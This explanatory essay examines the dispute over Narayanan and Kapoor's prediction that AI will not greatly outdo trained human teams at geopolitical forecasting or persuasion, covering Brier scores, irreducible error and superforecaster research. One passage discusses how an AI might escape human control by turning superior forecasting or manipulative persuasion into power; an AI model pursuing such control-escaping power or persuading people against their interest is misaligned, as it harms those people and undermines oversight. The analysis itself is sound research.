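# The dispute over whether humans are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion

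## The prediction and what it says

On 15 April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted that artificial intelligence would not greatly surpass skilled humans at forecasting world events or at talking people into acting against their own interest. The prediction takes up a few lines of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that humans have almost reached the limit. Writers who expect much faster progress in AI have disputed this ever since.

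### The wording

The authors predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They strengthened the human side of the comparison by adding, in parentheses, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made "the same prediction" for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Later arguments have depended on nearly every word of this prediction.

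The prediction does not put a number on "meaningfully outperform". Just before it, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses a much stronger phrase, AI that can "blow past human performance", with chess as the example. No human has had a chance against the best chess programs for years. An AI could hold a steady, measurable lead over the best forecasters without dominating them to that degree, and it is unclear whether the authors would count such a lead as meaningful. They acknowledge that they did not know how much to allow for small, familiar human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuaders or poor calibration in forecasters. (Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen.) So if an AI won people over only because it never got tired of arguing,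 it is unclear whether that would count under the prediction as it stands.

Because the prediction is about "trained humans", an AI that beats only the general public doesn't refute it. In forecasting, the usual opponent is the superforecaster, a person whose forecasts were repeatedly among the most accurate in scored tournaments. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. The best models apparently did better than the site's human crowd but clearly worse than a group of superforecasters. The prediction therefore held, though it would already have been in doubt if it had been about the crowd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on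 ForecastBench* found the best systems roughly level with superforecasters.

"Teams" and "simple automated tools" set a still higher standard for AI to beat. A simple tool might be a program that averages a team's forecasts and gives more weight to members with better records. The word "simple" matters because a team that may also consult the best AI system can copy its answer whenever the team has nothing to add, and so can hardly fall far behind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect advances in AI to improve both sides of the comparison. But a fair test can't let the humans use the AI system they are competing against.

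The term "geopolitical events" excludes weather, sport, share prices and much else. An AI that made large profits on the stock market would therefore not by itself refute the prediction, though it would cast some doubt on the reasoning behind it.

The phrase about self-interest narrows the persuasion half of the prediction more than most readers notice, as the authors complain. They point to an earlier evaluation in which language models had only to change what people said they believed, or get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unasked. The prediction also says "act", not "believe", so it could still hold if an AI were better than every living human at changing opinions on tax policy.

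The prediction has no deadline. The authors describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they decline to say what comes after that. They offer this picture as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. An AI that clearly beat the best human teams would be evidence against the prediction whenever it appeared, but a year without such an AI supports it only slightly.

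### The normal-technology view

The prediction belongs to a wider position, the normal-technology view, which holds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. On this view, AI's effects may be large, but they will arrive over decades and stay governable. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, the adoption of those products by users, and the slower diffusion through society that may require new laws and differently organised firms. They argue that each stage has a speed limit, and electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics, and they came only when factory owners redesigned whole plants around the production line. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the pace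 of human and organisational change to hold back the transformation of society more than any shortage of capability. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly does not depend on the prediction, since they think diffusion would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument about safety depends on it much more. To escape human control, an AI would need power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and intelligence alone does not provide that. Two obvious ways to turn intelligence into power are to forecast events better than everyone else and to persuade people to do things that harm them. If AI can do neither much better than people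 with AI tools, then superior intelligence brings less power than many fear, and control becomes "much more tractable", especially if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, adds that if most important problems are like elections, AI will not be miraculously good at choosing directions for AI research either, which would limit both how fast AI develops and what it can do to the world.

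### The disputants

The main opponents belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group in California. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, became widely known in 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario he wrote with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises it as AI agents outdoing humans at virtually every task within two years. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor that summer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their theses. The group says the deepest disagreement is over its belief that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that calculations about what AI cannot do will then be pointless. On forecasting, it grants that some error is irreducible and that its opponents "have chosen their example well", but sees no reason to place the limit at the human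 level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the group had mostly talked past them.

The two camps are on good terms and have looked hard for testable disagreements. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay that came out of that effort and appeared in Asterisk in November 2025, reports that both camps expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and expect early 2029 to look basically like the present. Most of their dispute is therefore about predictions that nobody can check yet. The dispute over forecasting is an exception, because scored contests produce new results every few months.

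Alexander, a physician who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026 that he generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had thought about this prediction longer than any other of theirs "without being able to find any decisive refutation". He calls it a great test case. If AI forecasters match the best humans and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near term. If the forecasters keep improving, AI may also pass the best humans in other skills. He thought a year would give a good idea of the answer and two years should settle it. By August, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he leaned about 70 to 30 towards AI going far beyond top humans.

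Daniel Reeves, who has studied how much prediction markets improve on simple statistical models, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander is too trusting when he extrapolates the progress of AI forecasters. He also argues that irreducible error in forecasting would support the normal-technology camp less than Alexander suggests. The second criticism is fair, because forecasting could have a low ceiling even if most other skills don't.

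### How to score a forecast and measure persuasion

Most of the forecasting evidence is reported as Brier scores. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it falls and 0.7² = 0.49 if it survives. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (The AI Futures Project's reply mistakenly refers to getting the "highest Brier score possible".) Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

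Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, an average of 0.21. One who says 90% will score 0.01 seven times in ten and 0.81 the other three, a worse average of 0.25, which is the same score as saying 50%.

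Comparing Brier scores means little unless the forecasters answered the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus's professionals score 0.13 better than someone who answers 50% every time, mostly on geopolitical questions. For prediction markets on sport, where leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, the same gap is 0.04. If 0.13 separates a paid professional from a person who knows nothing, a difference of 0.01 between two good forecasters is worth attention, provided there are enough questions to rule out luck.

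Measuring persuasion requires a control group, because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to talk with a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and 1,000 others to talk with it about gardening. Afterwards, 46% of the tax group and 40% of the gardening group support the tax, so the persuasion effect is 6 percentage points. (This is also a 15% relative increase, and press reports sometimes confuse the two figures.) To find out whether AI persuades better than people do, the experiment needs a third group that hears the case from a human. If the human's effect is 4 points, the AI's advantage is 2 points.

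When people answer on a scale instead of yes or no, researchers often express the effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. If support on a scale from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of 25, and a conversation moves the average by 5 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow the usual bell-shaped spread, that would move a person from the exact middle to above about 58% of the population. The unit lets readers compare experiments that used different scales, but the same 5-point shift is 0.5 standard deviations on a topic where opinions differ less and the standard deviation is 10.

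### Three claims that often run together

People who argue about the prediction tend to conflate three claims: that a limit exists, that humans are near it, and that AI will not pass humans by a margin that matters. The claims need different evidence, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

Hardly anyone disputes that a limit exists. In the example above, the forecaster who knew the true chance exactly still averaged 0.21, and greater intelligence could have brought that to zero only by finding new information. Persuasion presumably has a limit too, since no argument will get everybody to hand over their savings. But we can know that perfection is impossible without knowing how far the best humans are from the best possible performance.

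Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained teams with simple tools are very close to the limit, though they add that the limit moves, because better polling, for example, makes elections easier to forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks nobody has given a reason for putting the limit there. Alexander says the limit must be at least slightly above current human performance, if only because the best forecasters have bad days, and that the useful question is how far above.

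The prediction is that AI will not surpass humans by a margin that matters. It could be true even if the claim about the limit is false, or false even if that claim is true. Humans might be far from the limit and AI might still stall at their level, for example for want of good training data. Or humans might be close to the limit and the small remaining gap might still matter a great deal to someone who places thousands of bets. Second Thoughts adds that the prediction could come true and still give little comfort, because thinking of merely human quality, running at computer speed across a whole data centre, could have large effects. The rough equality between AI systems and superforecasters in mid-2026 does not settle which of these possibilities is right, because AI would reach the human level whether it was going to improve further or that level was nearly the top.

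## Irreducible error and the argument built on it

Whether AI forecasters pull away from the best humans depends largely on how much of the humans' remaining error is chance. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls this part "irreducible error" and attributes it to the randomness of the events themselves. Applying the idea takes care because nobody can observe that randomness directly.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the forecaster

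Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening, and a forecaster gives it a probability f. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) remains even if the forecaster knows the chance exactly. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a chance of 10% and about 0.01 for a chance of 1%. Its average over a set of questions is the irreducible error of that set.

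Because the score squares errors, moderate mistakes add little to it. A forecaster who misses the true chance by 10 percentage points on every question loses only 0.01, and one who misses by 20 points loses 0.04. Metaculus's professionals score about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than a constant 50%, but that score alone is consistent with typical misses of either size. If they typically miss by 10 points, 0.11 of their score comes from chance and they are close to the limit. If they typically miss by 20 points, only 0.08 comes from chance, and a perfect forecaster would cut their score by a third.

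The meaning of "true chance" is also less clear than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference between chance and ignorance with two examples, which the AI Futures Project quotes and disputes. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the 2% reflected only their ignorance, which further measurements removed. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, Narayanan and Kapoor think the number mostly reflects real chance in how the future will unfold, which more observation is unlikely to remove.

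The AI Futures Project replies that a god with complete foreknowledge would answer 0% or 100% in both cases. Forecasters also don't know some present facts that could be decisive for the risk of war, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon. And they disagree widely about that risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. These estimates can't all be right, so at least part of the spread must be due to ignorance.

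The group seems right that this is a matter of degree. But a forecaster does not have to decide whether the universe is deterministic. In practice, irreducible error is the uncertainty that remains after using all the facts anyone could obtain before the event. It therefore always depends on what evidence is available, and a claim that humans are near it is incomplete without specifying that evidence.

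### What skill can change

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into parts. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group, and count how often the events in each group happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of events in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high for a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. It is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, which is 0.25 if half of all the events happen.

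Suppose a forecaster answers 30% to 100 questions, 20 of which come true, and 70% to another 100, 80 of which come true. The calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01, the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and the score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. If the forecaster had answered 20% and 80% instead, the calibration error would have been zero and the score 0.16.

A forecaster can remove most calibration error almost mechanically, by checking old forecasts against outcomes and adjusting new ones accordingly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes an AI system that searches the news, returns probabilities and applies a statistical correction of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for some poor calibration in humans, so the dispute is mainly about resolution. To improve resolution, a forecaster needs to find evidence that separates cases that looked alike before, or get more out of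 the evidence already available.

Suppose that, given everything now known, half of all questions have a true chance of 20% and half have a true chance of 80%. The best possible forecaster says 20% and 80%, and expects to score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. New evidence, such as a better series of polls, then splits the 20% group into equal halves with chances of 5% and 35%, and the 80% group into equal halves with chances of 65% and 95%. The lowest expected score is now 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the questions at 5% and 95%, and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for those at 35% and 65%, so the average falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. Outcome uncertainty is still 0.25, but the highest attainable resolution has risen from 0.09 to 0.1125.

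People had put every case at 20% because they could not tell the 5% cases from the 35% cases. The polls let them do so, without making the events any less random. But suppose the evidence had been public all along, scattered through ten thousand local news reports that no human team had time to read. The limit would then have been 0.16 for the team and 0.1375 for any system that could read and weigh the reports. Either number could be called the irreducible error, and much of the argument between the two camps depends on which one they mean.

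### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that geopolitical outcomes are partly random, so no forecaster can reduce error below a certain minimum. They believe trained teams with simple tools are already close to that minimum, and conclude that no AI can beat those teams by much.

Both sides accept the randomness. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the distant future of a chaotic system without perfect knowledge of its starting state, so the ceiling on accuracy may have nothing to do with intelligence. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show how close human forecasters are to it.

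The amount of randomness also varies from question to question. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, guesses that even the easiest question in sport, whether the best team in a league will beat the worst, might be 90–10, while an easy geopolitical question, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month, could be 99–1 or better. The minimum scores at those odds are 0.09 and 0.01. He suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve almost no randomness for somebody who really understood AI and economics. That example is doubtful, since the answer also depends on laws not yet written. Still, humans could be near the limit in forecasting next month's election but far from it in forecasting the next 25 years.

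The argument depends mostly on the claim that humans are close to the minimum possible error. Good evidence for this would be very different methods, some using much more information and effort, all reaching nearly the same score. Repeated failure to improve the best human forecasts by adding anything to them would be even better evidence. A low human error score is not enough, because the questions may have been easy. A long plateau is not enough either, since human methods of predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at roughly 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

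Daniel Reeves, who argues in AGI Friday that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, has produced some of the convergence evidence. In 2010 he and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only 3% lower than the models' in sport and 6% lower for films. Football leagues arrange for even contests, which could explain the small gap, so the study also looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games the markets missed the result by about 13.0 to 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for a model based only on which team was at home and each team's record of wins and losses.

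Alexander answers that the gain looks small only because every gain in sport is small. Going from the simple model to the market improved predictions half as much as learning which two teams were playing. His correction is fair, but the study still found that the markets' extra information and money improved predictions very little. The larger problem for the normal-technology view is that the study covers sport and cinema, while the view's prediction is about geopolitics, where professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as markets have in sport.

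Adding another forecast to the best available one has improved it, at least for markets. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the consensus price on a set of questions from liquid prediction markets, but the combination of its forecasts and the market's did better than the market alone.

A worse forecaster can improve a better one's forecasts, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the market price reflects only whether a question belongs to the 20% group or the 80% group, which gives it a score of 0.16. A second forecaster cannot tell those groups apart, but can tell the questions at 5% and 65% from those at 35% and 95%. That forecaster can only answer 35% or 65%, and gets a worse score of 0.2275. But anyone who has both answers can identify all four kinds of question and score 0.1375. The second forecast could not have helped if the market price had already reflected all the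 relevant evidence.

So the market consensus was not at the limit. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a market price is not the forecast of a trained team, and the gain from combining could be too small to count as meaningful. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, says in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently beat individuals in randomised trials, and it objects to comparisons in which superforecasters mostly worked alone. If teams do better, even superforecasters are short of the limit when they work alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has to rest on teams, about which there is less evidence.

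Even if trained teams are near the minimum error possible with their evidence, an AI with more evidence could still beat them by a wide margin. Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten how an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to answer a question about the common cold, citing 212 sources. Human teams can search the web too, but a tool that reads and weighs 212 sources is more than a "simple automated tool". If an AI could read enough more than human teams, it would have more evidence than they do, and its minimum error would be lower.

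### Why at the human level?

The AI Futures Project sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, and doubts that there is a single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, and better tools keep raising the record further. The group says that if Narayanan and Kapoor had looked for the upper limit of forecasting in 1980, they would have picked professional pundits. In 2010 they would have picked single superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools. They would have been wrong each time. The group compares treating the current leader as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

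It adds an argument from evolution. Human abilities developed on the African savanna, where nothing selected for good Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had the best possible scores.

The group concedes more than the tone of its reply suggests. It thinks there is "probably some room to improve in forecasting", though perhaps not very much, and it finds a maximum close to current levels more plausible here than in, say, energy generation. In a footnote, it allows that the limits to forecasting are so poorly understood that they could be anywhere, "including exactly where we are now". It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor have given little evidence either way, and it expects most individual cognitive skills to have a maximum above the current human level.

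In their September 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the evolutionary argument because they don't think biology sets human ability. Nobody expects a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections, but modern forecasters can because they have data, training and tools. For the same reason, they say, the irreducible error can change. Better polling lowers it, and so does training that helps people use the polls, some of which may come out of research done with AI.

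This answers the argument from human evolution on the savanna, because the prediction compares AI with trained and equipped teams, and natural selection has little to do with how good those are. The argument from history holds up better. All the advances on the AI Futures Project's list came from finding, training or equipping forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of progress as central to their thesis. But if each advance reduced error, the best forecasters of 1980 and 2010 fell somewhat short of what was attainable, and we need a reason to think that the advances have nearly run out.

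History does not show that improvements will continue at the same rate, either. A reader who otherwise sided with the AI Futures Project pointed out in a comment on its post that athletes also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. Shrinking gains are what one would expect as performance approaches a limit.

### The comparison with chess

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outperform humans at chess because chess rewards enormous amounts of fast calculation. They describe the computational structure of forecasting, by contrast, as "relatively straightforward". They conclude that a trained team with fairly simple tools can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze", and that a machine that calculates a million times faster would gain almost nothing.

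One could test this claim about forecasting by giving the same AI system more computing time or more sources and seeing whether its scores level off. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such data. The claim is plausible for an election with good polls, where forecasting mostly means averaging the polls and allowing for their usual errors. It is less plausible for predicting whether a shaky coalition will last until spring, since the useful facts may be scattered among dozens of politicians' remarks in a language the team doesn't read.

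Chess also shows how little people can learn about a limit from human play alone, since nobody could have worked out from grandmasters' games how far computers would surpass them. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put the human back in front, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, and they may still be improving. Handicaps measure the gap better than results do, because a player who is only slightly closer to perfect might still win every game. Alexander rounds the human shortfall up to three pawns, which he puts at about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

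Chess involves no chance, so all error in chess is reducible in principle. A program can also play itself millions of times and learn each result immediately, whereas a forecaster may wait months for an answer and never sees the same election twice. Some readers of Alexander's draft raised this difference in training. He replies that it affects how hard it will be to build a superhuman forecaster, but that he uses chess only to ask how far top humans tend to be from the best possible play.

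Alexander then uses chess and two other comparisons to guess at the ceiling. On his scale, Metaculus's professionals score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI adds as much to the best humans as markets added to simple models in Reeves's study, its ceiling is about 56. If it adds as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, adds to ordinary superforecasters, the ceiling is 65. If humans are as far from the limit as they were in chess, it is 85. Alexander admits that the conversions are rough calculations done partly by AI. Each guess also assumes room for another advance of a familiar size, which is the point in dispute. Still, the guesses show that reasonable opinion ranges widely, from a ceiling just above the best human team to one far beyond it.

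Reeves thinks chess is a good guide to how AI will compare with humans at nearly everything except forecasting. In AGI Friday, he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but only slightly superhuman at forecasting. He says that doubting superintelligence because AI can't greatly outdo humans at forecasting is like doubting it because AI can't beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He limits his claim to the next couple of years and concedes that it might not hold for an actual superintelligence.

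### People who react

Geopolitics provides a better case for a nearby limit than computation does, because people, unlike chess positions and storms, can learn of a forecast and respond to it. If a respected forecaster announces that a party will narrowly lose a region, the party may send its money and volunteers there and win. Rivals also try to predict each other. A general may have to attack by one of two roads while the enemy tries to guess which. If the enemy guesses well, the general's best plan is to toss a coin, and then no intelligence, however great, can predict the road with better than 50% accuracy. By deliberately choosing at random, the general keeps the lowest possible expected Brier score at 0.25.

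A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, defended the prediction by arguing that people with conflicting goals study whatever stands in their way and change their behaviour, so anyone trying to predict or persuade them faces a moving target. The reader linked this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. The link seems weak, because those results concern what a formal system or a program can settle in every case and do not set a specific numerical limit on how accurate probabilities can be on average.

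Narayanan and Kapoor give a more concrete example, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, now their opponent, wrote in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects did not even get the direction right overall, which he conceded. This is only one essay by one forecaster, but he predicted the technology much better than people's responses to it, as one would expect on the normal-technology view.

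People's reactions to forecasts raise the minimum error, perhaps by a lot, but not all the way to the human level. A forecast kept private provokes no reaction, and governments and trading firms would have strong reasons to keep good ones private. Most political actors also have habits, factions and deadlines that make them partly predictable, and a forecaster who understood these better would do better. In poker, the cards are random and the opponents adapt, yet computer programs have beaten top professionals. An AI could similarly be better than humans at modelling how people react to forecasts.

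The argument is hard to apply to persuasion. A forecaster tries to estimate a probability, while a persuader tries to change it by choosing among an enormous number of possible messages. The limit would be the success rate of the best possible message to a given person, and there is no formula like p(1 − p) for that. Even if every message tried so far has failed, an untried one might work. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. But people urged to act against their own interest have good reason to resist, and they can walk away or ask a friend. This might well be a firmer barrier than randomness. Reeves is confident that the ceiling in forecasting is low, but accepts persuasion only tentatively as a meaningful test of the normal-technology view.

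### Where the prediction stood in 2026

In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan restated the idea more broadly. He said that chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and that "a surprising number of tasks" have similar inherent limits, with humans "pretty much already at those limits". He gave no new evidence that this is true of geopolitics or persuasion, and the analogy supports the claim that a limit exists much more strongly than the claim that humans are near it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *at a glance*, an index of their main essays, runs to August 2026. None of the titles it lists after the original essay suggests a return to the prediction.

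Narayanan's keynote shifted the emphasis in one respect, by describing a race between humans augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. He said he thinks humans can make sure they win it. They may, but winning with AI's help would not confirm the original prediction, which was about human teams with only simple automated tools.

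## What differences between human forecasters show

Some people forecast much better than others, and the AI Futures Project takes this as a reason to doubt that even the best are near a limit. Most of the evidence about these differences comes from work that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s.

### From pundits to superforecasters

Tetlock had noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from many experts, scored them against what happened, and published the results in 2005. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chimps throwing darts.

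In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and scored forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to measure how much each method helped.

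After the first year of the forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that no such drift occurred two years in a row.

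The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures are half of theirs. (Halving is exact for yes-or-no questions, which most of them were.)

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
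| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. These raw averages don't adjust for which questions forecasters chose to answer, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin when the researchers compared scores within each question. Much of the lead came from better resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

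It is hard to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. They made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they answered more questions. The researchers also left no comparable group of top performers to work alone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of ability, effort and strong teammates. All three probably matter. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork all predicted accuracy.

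### Training, teams and pooling

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Its benefits lasted through a season of eight to ten months. Among people working alone, it cut the error in the middle weeks from 0.195 to 0.18.

Putting untrained people into teams helped more, cutting it to 0.16. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more were more accurate. In the first year the researchers also showed some people the spread of other forecasts without letting them talk. This group did better than people who saw no other forecasts, but worse than the teams.

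The project then combined its members' forecasts with an algorithm. It gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. To see why the last step helps, suppose five people each start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. But somebody who had all five pieces of evidence could multiply the five odds together and get almost 99%. If all five people had read the same article, 70% would be right. Members of real groups share some of their evidence but not all of it, so the algorithm pushes the average by a moderate amount. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%.

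Even simple pooling can make forecasts much more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025, 38 of its questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance.

Superforecasters seem to gain much less from pooling algorithms. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say that such algorithms have not generally made superforecasters significantly more accurate. This could be because superforecasters are near the limit. It could also be because they have already shared their evidence, which leaves less for extremising to correct, and because no averaging method can recover a fact that the whole team missed.

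### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The project is famous partly for the claim that its amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts. In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues later compared the project's best method with a prediction market inside the intelligence services, and found the method 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so it is unclear where his figure came from.

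The comparison is weaker than it sounds, as technicalities (a username) and Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, written for the consultancy Arb Research. The project combined its forecasts with a sophisticated algorithm, while the analysts used a market that apparently had little trading. When the project's own forecasters used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Their plain average did notably worse. Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they said several others came within 2% of it.

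The study also did not test superforecasters separately. Its algorithm pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. Technicalities and Yagudin first described the winners as superforecasters, but corrected this after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that no direct comparison exists. As an indirect comparison, they note that a year later, a market made up of superforecasters was about as accurate as the pooling algorithm.

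The comparison of the two markets is more relevant to the dispute about limits. The analysts had secret evidence as well as everything in the newspapers, so their minimum possible error should have been lower. If the secret evidence gave them no visible advantage, perhaps little was left to predict. I don't put much weight on this, though, because prices in a market with few traders can fail to reflect good evidence. A commenter on the Arb post also pointed out that analysts may have been betting outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble.

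### A long tail of talent

The AI Futures Project argues that talent has a long upper tail, so larger populations keep producing better forecasters. This fits the Good Judgment Project, which found its 60 best forecasters among a few thousand volunteers, mostly American men with degrees. It would be odd if nobody better existed among eight billion people. Later contests found strong newcomers. Technicalities and Yagudin mention a tournament in which Yagudin's team scored four times better than a team of designated top forecasters on relative Brier score, which measures accuracy against other entrants.

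Even if a few forecasters are far more talented than the rest, their scores may be only slightly better. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4, so each step up requires a vastly larger population. Talent can also remove only the forecaster's own error. Being off by 10 percentage points, a typical miss, adds only 0.01 to a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. A rarer talent who is off by 5 points adds 0.0025, so a perfect forecaster would beat that person by only 0.0025.

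Differences between people show that most of them are below the limit, but not how far below it the best are. In the middle weeks, untrained people working alone scored 0.10 worse than superforecasters, so roughly that much of the untrained group's error was avoidable. The superforecasters' score of 0.095 sets a rough upper bound on the irreducible error for the questions they answered, but no lower bound. Mellers and colleagues say that nobody knows how close forecasters are to the best possible performance.

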